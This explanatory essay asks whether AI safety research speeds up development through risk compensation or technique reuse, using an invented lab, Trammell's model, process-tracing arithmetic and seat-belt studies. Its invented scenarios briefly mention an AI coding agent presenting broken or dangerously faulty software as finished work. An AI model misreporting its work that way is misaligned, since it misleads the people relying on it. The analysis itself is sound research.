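# Empirical evidence that would distinguish risk compensation from technique reuse at AI labs

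## How can safety research speed up AI development?

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. Researchers train models to behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside them, and build safeguards that lower the risk from a given model. Much of this work takes place at the companies that build the most capable AI, and some researchers suspect that it also helps those companies develop AI faster.

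Safety research could speed up AI development through risk compensation or technique reuse. Risk compensation means offsetting some or all of a safety gain by acting more dangerously, which for an AI company means building or releasing more capable AI, or doing so sooner. Technique reuse means using a method or finding from safety research to make AI systems more capable, cheaper or more useful. Only risk compensation depends on what a company believes about risk and how much danger it decides to accept.

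Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. A safety framework is a lab's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding when a model crosses a danger threshold. A system card is a lab's published report on a particular model. It covers the tests the lab ran, the safeguards it added and the risk it thinks remains.

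The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. OpenAI, for instance, commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It classed GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. The tests it reported, listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), included troubleshooting of laboratory work and an outside evaluation of the model's knowledge of virology.

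### The two routes at an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Alder has finished training a new model. Tests show that it gives real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen, and Alder's safety framework forbids releasing such a model without a strong safeguard, so Alder keeps selling its older, weaker model. Then its safety team builds a misuse classifier, a small separate model that reads each request and blocks those that look like attempts to make a weapon. Alder's managers decide the remaining risk is acceptable and release the new model five months earlier than they otherwise would have.

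The classifier made Alder willing to release the new model, but it did not make the model more capable. It probably made the model slightly worse to use, since it will also block some harmless chemistry questions. The classifier could speed up the release only because Alder faced a binding safety constraint, meaning a concern or rule about safety that was holding the lab back. If Alder had been waiting for more chips, or for a launch date that the sales department had picked, the classifier would not have made the release any earlier.

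In another scenario, Alder is not holding anything back. Its safety team develops a method for catching bad answers, in which a second model checks the first model's work for errors and false statements. This is meant to keep an AI agent from presenting broken code as finished. The team that trains Alder's models then uses the checker to score practice answers during the next training run, and the next model writes better code. Nobody at Alder has changed their mind about risk, and the checker would have worked just as well at a company whose managers had never considered safety.

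The same safety research can speed up AI development through both risk compensation and technique reuse. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) suggested that training on human feedback may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models because it made the models more reliable. Trammell also raised the separate possibility that this training had helped produce more advanced capabilities.

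### When a release counts as risk compensation

People discussing cases like Alder's classifier often conflate three claims: that the safeguard allowed the release, that the release offset part of the safety gain, and that total risk did not fall. An example with invented numbers shows how these claims differ.

Suppose Alder's old model, sold without the classifier, has a 4 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a serious attack. Adding the classifier and changing nothing else would cut that chance to 1 in 1,000, a safety gain of 3 in 1,000. Instead, Alder replaces the old model with the new one and puts the classifier on that.

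If the new model's extra danger lies entirely in requests that the classifier blocks, the risk after the release is still 1 in 1,000. The classifier made the release possible, and Alder kept the whole safety gain. If the risk rises to 2 in 1,000, the release has cancelled a third of the gain, though the risk is still half what it was before the classifier. At 4 in 1,000 the gain is gone, and at 5 in 1,000 the public would have been safer if the classifier had never been invented. Trammell describes the last three outcomes as partial, full and more than full offsetting. All three are risk compensation, but the first outcome is not, because the release left the gain intact.

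The claims also need different evidence. Showing that a safeguard permitted a release requires knowing what the lab would have done without it. Showing that the release used up part of the safety gain also requires an estimate of how dangerous the new model is compared with the old one under the same safeguard. Almost no such estimates exist. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of proposals to slow AI development, points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

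Permission alone is weak evidence of anything worse, because safety frameworks are supposed to work this way. A lab that promises to hold a model until the safeguards are good enough will release it once they are. But METR describes the purpose of the frameworks as keeping risk at "an acceptable level", and a lab that aims for an acceptable level rather than the lowest it could reach can offset each improvement in safety with a more dangerous model. Whether labs do so depends partly on how firmly the frameworks constrain them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth": some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

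Aviation went through something like full offsetting. Trammell observes that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, no one would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are. Early safety improvements made flying common and so made crashes common. Once planes were in wide use, further work greatly lowered the chance of a crash on any given flight. A rise in total risk can be worth accepting, since few people would give up flying to get rid of plane crashes. The worry about AI is that an accident might be one that nobody recovers from.

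### Does safety work raise total risk?

One argument is that safety research can speed up deployment by making a company willing to release a system it would otherwise hold back. A company will not deploy a system that it expects to fail disastrously, because the system would be unprofitable and might kill the people who built it. But the company would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. The rest would fall on everyone else, including people not yet born, so the company will tolerate more risk than is good for the world, up to some limit. If safety research brings the risk just under that limit, the company will deploy a system that the world would have been better off without.

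The strength of this argument depends on how AI systems fail. If safety is close to all-or-nothing, so that systems look safe until one suddenly is not, fixing the visible faults of early systems would make them profitable and build confidence while doing little to prevent the sudden failure. If the underlying problem is also very hard, a modest amount of research hardly makes a system less dangerous but may do a lot to get it deployed. If failures are instead a matter of degree, all safety work reduces the harm somewhat, and the argument is much weaker.

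*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Its author assumes that cautious labs adopt new safety standards and slow down, that reckless labs ignore the standards and don't slow down, and that an early lead grows because more capable labs attract more investment and have better AI to help with their research. Under these assumptions, strong safety research without regulation would give the lead to the most reckless company. This is not risk compensation, because the lab that adopts the safety research slows down, whereas Alder sped up.

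The post calls the premise that caution slows a lab down "perhaps the weakest", and concedes that better safety research might make testing cheaper. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* also doubts the premise. It leaves this mechanism off its main list because it seemed "somewhat falsified" now that Anthropic, a safety-minded lab, has taken the lead.

*Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, warns that safety research may accidentally speed up capabilities, and advises researchers to favour work that advances safety more than capability. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2026 post, applies this concern to a plan to improve the skills that AI systems would need to do safety research themselves. It objects that the same weaknesses hold back both safety research and AI development. Current systems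 reason poorly about messy conceptual questions and are unreliable on tasks that have no answer key. Fixing those weaknesses for safety research would probably fix them for AI development too.

The obvious objection is that labs already spend billions on capability, so a few safety researchers are unlikely to find anything the labs have missed. The post argues that supporters of the plan can't make this objection while also saying that the skills in question are neglected and easy to improve. If they are, and they overlap with the skills used in AI development, then some easy gains in AI development remain. This is a good answer to people who want to improve capabilities on purpose, but it is weaker against ordinary safety work. The post predicts that work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) will have more limited side effects, but warns that some of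 it is useful for both safety and capabilities.

A third group thinks both effects are small compared with the benefit. They argue that safety researchers are a minority of the people working on AI and aren't trying to speed it up. Labs also have strong commercial reasons to look for useful methods, so the ones safety researchers discover would mostly have been found later anyway. Researchers who avoided every method that makes models more useful would also have to give up many of the realistic ways to make them safe.

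On risk compensation, one reader of Trammell's essay objected in 2024 that labs were showing no meaningful restraint, so a safety advance could not lead them to relax it. Trammell largely agreed that this was true at the time, but thought there was a good chance it would change as the potential benefits and dangers of AI systems grew. The frameworks published since then promise restraint, and the disagreement is now about whether those promises constrain what labs do. Whether safety work is net positive overall remains a matter of judgement. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* tentatively puts the probability that it has been so far at about 60 percent.

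### Other routes with the same visible result

A lab can also speed up after a safety advance for reasons that involve neither a greater tolerance for danger nor a borrowed technique.

- Customer trust: businesses may prefer to buy from a lab that they think is safe, for fear of leaked data for example, and the extra revenue pays for more computing power, a possibility that the author of the P(doom) post allows for.
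- Lighter regulation: policymakers who see safety research going well may impose fewer limits, and *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work, on how much such results will shape policy.
- Recruitment: safety work draws talented people and money into AI, some of which ends up in building it, and the same list notes that safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
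- Replacement of a lab's own safety work: when outsiders do safety research, a lab can do less of its own and move the staff to capability, which Trammell calls crowding out and keeps separate from risk compensation.

### Why the route matters for action

A remedy for one route can do almost nothing about the other. Suppose Alder's researchers fear that their work is speeding up AI and decide not to publish. Keeping the answer checker paper private may limit technique reuse, because rival labs will learn the method later or not at all, although Alder's own training team still has it. Keeping the classifier paper private does almost nothing about risk compensation at Alder, because the managers still know that the classifier works, and they release the model. Critch (2024) argues more generally, in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, that the effect of a technical safety idea depends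 on who receives it and what they do with it.

Trammell suggests a policy that raises safety and caps capability together, so that a lab cannot turn the safety gain into a stronger model. Under such a cap, Alder could still put its classifier on the models it is allowed to sell, and the public would keep most of the benefit. But the answer checker would still make it cheaper and quicker to build a model up to the limit, and a company not covered by the cap could use the method to exceed it.

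Under a cap on risk, better safety research speeds up AI development by design. One current proposal, from the AI Futures Project, would limit the existential risk that each frontier company may run in a month, with 1 percent as the example figure. Gan shows that the more productive safety research is under such a limit, the less the limit delays development.

The same distinction affects which research topics to choose. Someone worried about technique reuse would look for safeguards that don't improve a model's general performance, and Alder's classifier is close to ideal. Someone worried about risk compensation would find the classifier more troubling than Alder's other invention, because it let the lab release a model it had been holding back. In that case, Trammell advises working on the safety of systems that labs will deploy anyway.

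## What does each route predict that the other does not?

Trammell's advice to work on the safety of systems that labs will deploy anyway rests on a small mathematical model of one AI lab. The model covers only risk compensation, but one added assumption extends it to technique reuse. The extended model predicts that the two routes differ in which labs speed up and in what would make them slow down again.

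### How a lab trades survival for capability

In Trammell's model, a deployed AI system either causes an existential catastrophe, from which humanity never recovers, or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is exp(-C/S), where S is the amount of safety work behind the system and C measures both how capable the system is and how widely the lab deploys it. This probability is 1 when C is zero, falls as C grows and rises with S. It depends only on the ratio of C to S, so it stays the same if a lab doubles both.

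The lab's payoff is C + k if the system turns out to be safe and zero if there is a catastrophe. Trammell measures C in units of benefit to the lab. The constant k is the value of surviving without the AI system. It is positive if the people at the lab would rather live without AI than die in a catastrophe, which Trammell takes to be the usual case.

The lab maximizes its expected payoff, exp(-C/S) × (C + k). Increasing C raises the payoff from survival, C + k, at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival, exp(-C/S), at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab gains from adding capability until the two rates are equal, so its best choice is C = S - k. If S is smaller than k, the lab deploys nothing.

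With k = 1 and S = 3, the lab picks C = 2 and the probability of survival is 51 percent. (These percentages illustrate the model and are not estimates of real danger.) Suppose outside researchers raise S to 4. If the lab left C at 2, survival would rise to 61 percent. But the lab's best choice is now C = 3, which lowers survival to 47 percent. The safety work has made a catastrophe more likely, even though the lab judges the risks correctly and would much rather avoid one.

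Trammell explains this result by comparing the lab to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If carrots become cheaper, the shopper buys more of them, and may buy fewer potatoes if the two are close substitutes. Capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. Safety work acts like a cut in the price of carrots, because each extra unit of capability now reduces the chance of survival by less. When k is zero, the lab uses the whole improvement to increase capability, and the chance of survival stays at about 37 percent however much safety work anyone does. When k is positive, the lab increases capability even further, and the chance of survival falls. Safety work raises the chance of survival only when k is negative, meaning that the people at the lab consider life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

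One reader objected that the formula gives every positive C some danger, although some AI applications clearly pose no existential threat. Trammell answered that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system without that risk. The full offset does not depend on the exact curve. If survival is 1 - C²/S and k is zero, the lab's best choice keeps survival at two-thirds for any S.

### Adding a ceiling and technique reuse

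So far the model assumes that more capability always benefits the lab. In practice capability has costs, and beyond some point, which Trammell calls C-bar, a stronger or more widely deployed system would not be worth building even if it were perfectly safe. The lab now chooses S - k or C-bar, whichever is lower. Once it reaches C-bar, it gains nothing by taking more risk, so further safety work makes everyone safer.

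Trammell's model does not include technique reuse, but a simple extension can add it. In the extension, risk compensation still works through S, and technique reuse works through C-bar, the most that a lab would build or deploy if safety were no concern. A reused method raises C-bar. The table shows what the lab does when k = 1.

| Situation | S | C-bar | Lab's choice of C | Probability of survival |
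|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns hold the lab back | 3 | 5 | 2 | 51% |
| Same lab after more safety work | 4 | 5 | 3 | 47% |
| Same lab after technique reuse | 3 | 6 | 2 | 51% |
| Lab is at its ceiling | 8 | 5 | 5 | 54% |
| Same lab after more safety work | 9 | 5 | 5 | 57% |
| Same lab after technique reuse | 8 | 6 | 6 | 47% |

At S = 3, only the fear of catastrophe keeps the lab from building much more than it does. More safety work therefore lets it build more, while raising the ceiling makes no difference. At S = 8, the lab already builds as much as is worth building, so extra reassurance does not change its plans. A method that raises the ceiling does, and survival drops from 54 to 47 percent even though nobody at the lab has become more tolerant of risk.

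The extension leaves out an important possibility, which is that a method from safety research might also make weaker models cheaper or more profitable. That could change the choice of a lab below its ceiling. Trammell also considers the hard cap unrealistic, since it implies that a lab's sensitivity to safety disappears all at once. Trammell observes that making planes 1 percent safer would probably make pilots slightly more careless, though by less than 1 percent. With a gradual limit, most labs would respond a little to both kinds of change, and the contrast would be one of degree.

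How far a lab is below its ceiling therefore matters a great deal. Trammell's example is heroin, which far fewer people use than alcohol, presumably because it is so dangerous. If someone made heroin as safe as alcohol, its use might grow so much that it caused more deaths than alcohol does now. Flying is different because passengers would gain little from a reckless flight beyond a slightly cheaper ticket. Trammell suggests that the same difference explains why risk compensation appears stronger in motor racing than in ordinary driving.

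### Whether safety was holding labs back

The reader of Trammell's essay who saw no meaningful restraint at AI labs in 2024 was in effect placing them at their ceiling, and thought they might stay there for good. Labs at their ceiling have no restraint left to loosen in response to a safety advance, so the advance makes the outcome safer.

Trammell expected this to change with a future system that offers enormous benefits if it works but carries a large risk of disaster. A lab considering such a system would probably stop well below its ceiling, and would then respond strongly to good news about safety. Labs appear to have held some models back in 2026, which weakens the objection.

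The reader's second argument does not depend on the date. Even if every lab showed restraint, the greatest danger might come from the one that thought the risk was unusually small and went ahead. Safety research that helps labs agree about the risk would make that less likely, and the reader thought much technical work does this. Trammell accepted the point for work that mainly informs people. An evaluation that reveals a danger, for example, gives a lab a reason to slow down. But S in the model stands for work that makes the system itself less dangerous.

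*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a related model from Carlsmith (2025), in which a lab stays safe only while its systems are less capable than the most capable system it could handle safely. The lab therefore needs to restrain its capabilities whenever it is about to exceed that limit. A lab that ignores the limit will not speed up when safety research raises it. So if no lab was holding back in 2024, risk compensation cannot explain any speed-up that year, and a safety advance that sped up AI development must have done so in another way.

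### Competition between labs

Trammell's lab has no rivals, whereas *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) introduced an interactive tool for exploring a model in which several companies compete. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, describes a curve showing the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve so that a system with the same performance is safer. The breakthrough also makes riskier, higher-performing systems more attractive, and companies move towards them to beat their rivals, which can erase the whole safety benefit.

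This model has a ceiling too, which Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary. Companies that care little about safety may already operate at the boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive, so a safety improvement always reduces their risk. More cautious companies operate below it and can still speed up. A small improvement may then not raise total safety, which rises only once safety is cheap enough for these companies to reach the boundary.

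Modeling Cooperation is less pessimistic than Trammell. It considers a rise in total risk possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice, because the result depends on two restrictive assumptions, that the safety improvement works at every level of performance and that a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Trammell finds that risk can rise without competition, but also assumes that safety work helps at every level of capability. Work that protects only weaker systems would give a lab much less reason to build a stronger one.

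In a footnote, Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the model ignores the possibility that a safety improvement could help researchers develop technologies that push the performance boundary outwards. The group expects some risk compensation would follow, though probably less than when companies are far from the boundary. But moving the boundary this way is technique reuse, and it could speed up a company even if its attitude to risk had not changed. The model was not meant to estimate how often that happens.

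The model of competing developers in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) has the same gap. Each developer divides its computing power between safety and performance, and performance depends only on its own share, so a discovery made by the safety team cannot improve it. Performance can, however, make safety harder or easier to achieve. The paper also distinguishes between improving a system through investment and letting an existing system do more, as when a carmaker allows its self-driving mode on city streets as well as on motorways. Risk compensation can take the second form, which leaves the underlying system unchanged, whereas technique reuse always requires a change to the system or to how the lab makes it.

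Competition also makes it harder to tell which route a given lab took. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants in a simulated technology race chose between safe and unsafe development each round, and unsafe choices raised their own risk of a setback. Willingness to take risks did not by itself explain who chose unsafe development; early habits, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind also mattered. If a safety advance lets one lab release a model early, a rival may rush to catch up even if it neither trusts the safety result nor uses the method.

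### Predictions that differ

Both routes predict that AI development will go faster after some safety advances. Telling them apart requires situations where only one route would produce a change. The table follows from the extended model and the definitions of the two routes.

| What to look at | Risk compensation | Technique reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Which labs speed up | Labs that safety concerns were holding back, if they believe the result | Labs that were already building or releasing as much as they could |
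| Whether the method appears in the faster system | Perhaps as a safeguard, but it need not improve performance | Yes, in the system or in its training, where it improves performance or lowers cost |
| Decision-makers do not know that safety has improved | No speed-up | The same speed-up |
| Decision-makers get reassuring evidence but no new method | Speed-up | No speed-up |
| Someone refutes the safety result, but the method still improves performance | The lab slows down or restores its restrictions | The lab keeps using the method and does not slow down |

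The first row is hard to apply from outside, because a lab may be cautious about one danger but not another, or at only one stage of its work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A lab could respond to a safety advance by starting a training run it had postponed. Someone who watched only release dates would not notice until much later.

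The method's presence in a faster system also doesn't show which route was taken. Alder's misuse classifier, for example, is part of the model that the lab released early, but risk compensation explains the early release. The method's complete absence is more informative, because technique reuse is ruled out if nobody used the method or anything learned from it to build the faster system.

The rows about what decision-makers know have a parallel in medicine. A vaccine protects the body, but people who know they are vaccinated may also take more risks. *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour* (Gonçalves, Olliaro and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which vaccination raises the share of people with many social contacts from 30 to 70 percent. The vaccine would prevent 42.5 percent of cases if behaviour stayed the same, but it prevents only 32.5 percent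 when behaviour changes. A study that counted cases without recording behaviour would find the lower figure and could not show how much the extra contacts had reduced the vaccine's protection.

*Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski, 2023) describes a four-group trial that separates the two effects by varying the injection and the information independently. Half of the participants get the vaccine and half a placebo. Within each half, some people hear that they got the vaccine and others that they got the placebo. If people with the same injection fare differently depending on what they heard, the difference comes from belief. Researchers have used this design for nicotine, alcohol and caffeine. As far as Stensrud and colleagues know, nobody has used it for vaccines, since a false message could lead someone to take a dangerous risk.

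At Alder, the equivalent would be to give the training team a new method while hiding the safety gain from the managers, and at other times to reassure the managers without giving the training team anything. No lab would do this. Trammell mentions secret safety improvements as an extreme case and doubts that they are practical, because a safety insight has no effect until a lab knows about it and uses it. But people in a lab learn things at different times. Engineers may adopt a method months before the managers hear of it. An outside audit may show that an existing model is less dangerous than the managers feared, without giving the engineers any technique they could use. If Alder brings a launch forward after such an audit, technique reuse is a poor explanation.

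Managers who happen not to hear about the safety research may still feel safer if the training method makes Alder's new model noticeably more reliable. Stensrud and colleagues describe a similar problem in trials. Participants in a vaccine trial can guess their group from side effects such as a sore arm, and a visible benefit can also reveal who received a treatment. They propose asking participants what they believe they received. Recording what managers believed at the time of a decision would serve the same purpose.

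### When a safety result turns out to be wrong

A refuted safety result is a strong test because the refutation can remove the reassurance while leaving the method useful. Suppose Alder has held back a coding agent because it might present dangerously faulty software as finished work. The managers release the agent once they have the answer checker, which they trust to catch serious faults. The training team uses the same checker to train the next model. A year later, university researchers show that the checker misses rare but dangerous faults, although it still catches ordinary ones.

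If risk compensation explains the early release, we would expect Alder to withdraw the agent, limit what it can do or delay the next version, because the managers have now lost their reason for thinking that the agent was safe. If technique reuse explains the speed-up, we would expect Alder to go on as before. The training team has lost very little, because a checker that finds ordinary faults still helps to train a better programmer.

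Trammell's model can represent this, because a lab acts on the value of S it believes. If the true value is 3 but a mistaken safety result makes the lab believe it is 4, then with k = 1 and a ceiling of 5, the lab raises C from 2 to 3, and the true probability of survival falls from 51 to 37 percent. After the refutation, the lab returns to C = 2. Now suppose that S is 8, the lab is at its ceiling, and a reused method has raised that ceiling from 5 to 6. If the safety result had also made the lab believe that S was 9, correcting that belief would leave C at 6.

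Most other explanations for a speed-up, such as a rival's launch, a delivery of new chips or a rise in demand, could make Alder release a model soon after a safety advance. They would not normally make Alder pull back just when outside researchers publish a refutation of the checker. The researchers choose the publication date, so it is unlikely to coincide with Alder's commercial calendar.

The test is much less informative if Alder does not slow down, because risk compensation could have caused the original speed-up and something else could be preventing a reversal. Alder's customers may now depend on the agent, or the lab may have published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which it cannot take back. Its managers may reject the criticism, or may have added another safeguard in the meantime. Competition may have become so strong that they no longer let safety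 concerns stop them. The race experiment's finding about early habits also suggests that people who start out taking risks may keep taking them.

A slowdown isn't always evidence of risk compensation either. If the researchers showed that the checker was useless even for ordinary faults, the training team would drop it, and technique reuse would also predict slower progress. Alder might also withdraw the agent because of embarrassing headlines or pressure from a regulator, while its managers still believed it was safe. The test therefore works best when a refutation removes the reassurance but leaves the method useful and attracts little public attention, which is probably rare.

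### How much a clue is worth

Historians and political scientists often have to explain a single event from scattered evidence, and many use process tracing to do it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines this method as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, which researchers choose and analyse in light of their hypotheses. The researcher works out what each explanation implies about the steps leading to the event, then looks for traces of those steps.

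Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, judges a prediction by how certain and how unique it is. A certain prediction must come true if the explanation is right. A unique prediction is one that no rival explanation makes. Combining these properties gives four kinds of test, which apply to AI labs as follows:

- A hoop test is certain but not unique, so failing it eliminates an explanation while passing it proves little. Risk compensation must pass one: safety concerns must have been holding the lab back before the advance.
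- A smoking-gun test is unique but not certain. A slowdown after a narrow refutation comes close to one for risk compensation, since few other explanations predict it, but the lack of a slowdown settles little.
- A doubly decisive test is both certain and unique. A lab that varied methods and reassurance independently, like the four-group vaccine trial, would provide one.
- A straw-in-the-wind test is neither. A launch soon after a safety advance belongs here, because it fits both routes and several unrelated explanations.

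Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because the strength of a test depends on what the researcher already knows and how precisely the hypothesis is worded. Likelihood ratios allow finer distinctions. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a clue if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if another is true. Fairfield and Charman (2015) explain in *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing* that multiplying the odds between two explanations before seeing the clue by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

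Suppose someone starts with even odds between risk compensation and technique reuse, then learns that a lab released a stronger model three months after a safety advance. If the probability of this release was 0.8 under risk compensation and 0.6 under technique reuse, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, so the odds move to 1.33 to 1 in favour of risk compensation. The release is weak evidence because it was almost as likely under technique reuse.

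Suppose the lab pulls the model after a narrow refutation, and that the probability of this is 0.4 under risk compensation and 0.05 under technique reuse. Even odds then move to 8 to 1 in favour of risk compensation. The withdrawal was less likely than not under risk compensation, but it is far better evidence than the launch date because it was much less likely still under technique reuse. If the lab had not pulled the model, the probabilities would have been 0.6 and 0.95, and the odds would have moved to about 1.6 to 1 in favour of technique reuse. With these numbers, a withdrawal is much stronger evidence than its absence.

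Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On this scale, the launch date provides a little over 1 decibel of evidence, about the smallest change in belief that people can judge reliably, and the slowdown provides 9. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000 to 1, as decisive. Four clues as strong as the slowdown would together exceed that threshold if they were independent.

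It is difficult to establish that two pieces of evidence are independent. If an executive tells a journalist that better safeguards made a launch possible and the lab's blog gives the same account, both statements may come from one communications plan, so the second adds little. Fairfield and Charman show that two pieces of evidence can be independent under one hypothesis and closely linked under another, so researchers must judge each new piece in light of the evidence they have already counted.

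### When both routes may be at work

Comparing only two explanations leaves out the possibility that both are true. Alder's managers may have relaxed because of the checker while its engineers used the checker to train a better model. Fairfield and Charman discuss a similar problem in research on Latin American presidents who campaigned against free-market reforms and then introduced them. The presidents may have thought the reforms would serve voters, wanted to profit from them personally, or both, so Fairfield and Charman suggest separate hypotheses for different mixtures of motives. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) also discusses how to keep hypotheses from overlapping and how to compare more than two.

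The simplest set of hypotheses for a speed-up at an AI lab is risk compensation alone, technique reuse alone, both, or neither. "Neither" includes causes such as a rival's launch or cheaper chips. The following example gives the four hypotheses equal starting probabilities and uses two clues: the lab slows down after a narrow refutation, and, according to its records, the safety method improved the faster model. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that the clues are independent under each hypothesis.

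| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of the slowdown | Probability of the records | Probability after both clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation only | 25% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Technique reuse only | 25% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 10% |
| Both | 25% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 79% |
| Neither | 25% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1% |

When all four hypotheses are considered, the clues clearly favor "both". If only the two single-route hypotheses were considered, the same clues would cancel out and leave even odds. The slowdown alone would have raised risk compensation and "both" to 44 percent each. Good evidence for one route is therefore not evidence against the other, so a researcher who finds a memo in which a manager credits a safeguard still has to check what the engineers did with the safeguard.

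Even four hypotheses are too coarse to show how much each route contributed. "Both" includes a lab where reassurance brought a launch forward by a year and a borrowed method saved a week, as well as a lab where those figures were reversed. Measuring each route's contribution requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, not just a probability for each hypothesis.

The numbers also look more exact than they are. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, the published version of Fairfield and Charman's paper, cautions that researchers cannot specify such probabilities unambiguously for qualitative evidence. Two careful people could read the same memo and assign it different likelihood ratios, but writing the ratios down shows where they disagree. For example, one person may think that a lab would pull a model after bad publicity whatever its managers believed, and so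 give the slowdown a probability of 0.3 under technique reuse instead of 0.05. The likelihood ratio then drops from 8 to 1.33, and the slowdown is no stronger as evidence than the launch date.

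## How have researchers measured risk compensation in driving and motor racing?

Researchers have studied risk compensation on roads for about half a century, with much better data than anyone has on AI labs. As with vaccines, comparing deaths before and after a safety device is introduced shows only the combined effect of the device itself and any change in behaviour.

Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, describes the relationship with a formula:

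actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change in safety

The expected change is what engineers predict if everyone behaves as before, and f measures how users respond. Suppose engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 10 percent. If f is 0, deaths fall by 10 percent. If f is -0.4, they fall by 6 percent, and if f is -1, they do not fall at all. Below -1, users' response more than offsets the expected benefit, and deaths rise. Evans's example is a five-year study of painted pedestrian crossings, in which vehicles hit 177 people at 400 marked crossings and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but even after allowing for that, pedestrians were hit at about twice the rate there.

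Evans prefers not to call f "risk compensation", because a disappointing result can have other causes, such as an overly optimistic prediction by the engineers. Researchers have therefore looked for outcomes that a device cannot affect directly, such as the deaths of people outside the car.

### Car safety rules in the United States

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit several safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. All except the brakes protect people once a crash has begun.

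In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Peltzman (1975) studied the effects of car safety rules. He analysed US accident data from 1947 to 1972, according to a literature review by Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. Peltzman found that the rules had no effect on the overall death rate, that some of the burden had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that accidents that damaged only property had increased. He concluded that the evidence was "broadly consistent" with drivers taking more risks after the rules came in.

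The shift in deaths towards pedestrians is better evidence of risk compensation than the unchanged total, because new features that failed to work would not have caused more pedestrians to die. But Peltzman inferred the change in driving from accident statistics, and anything else that endangered pedestrians in those years could have produced the same pattern.

*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other research in which belts and federally regulated designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) analyzed records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, controlling for vehicle type and age. The federal standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile, and about 37,000 fewer deaths in total.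 Regulated vehicles also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts.

The disagreement continued into the 1980s. In *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, Graham and Garber (1984) noted that many researchers still thought the standards had saved no lives, and that these researchers inferred that people were driving more dangerously.

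### Seat-belt laws

US states adopted seat-belt laws at different times, which made a better test possible. New York's law came first, in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire had passed one by the end of 1997. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They had data on belt use, mostly from roadside surveys. They also counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which matters because a driver's belt can affect people outside the car only by changing how the driver behaves.

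When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, the association between higher seat belt use and more non-occupant deaths disappeared or reversed. A simpler comparison had seemed to show strong risk compensation, because deaths among both occupants and non-occupants were higher where more people wore belts. But people may also be more likely to wear belts where the roads are dangerous.

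Cohen and Einav then used seat belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that road danger had not caused. This method works only if states did not pass the laws in response to rising deaths. They argue that the dates depended mainly on politics, such as whether a governor had filled the legislative session with other business, and they found no sign that earlier trends in deaths predicted a law. Belt use rose by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), and by about 11 points where police needed another reason to stop the car.

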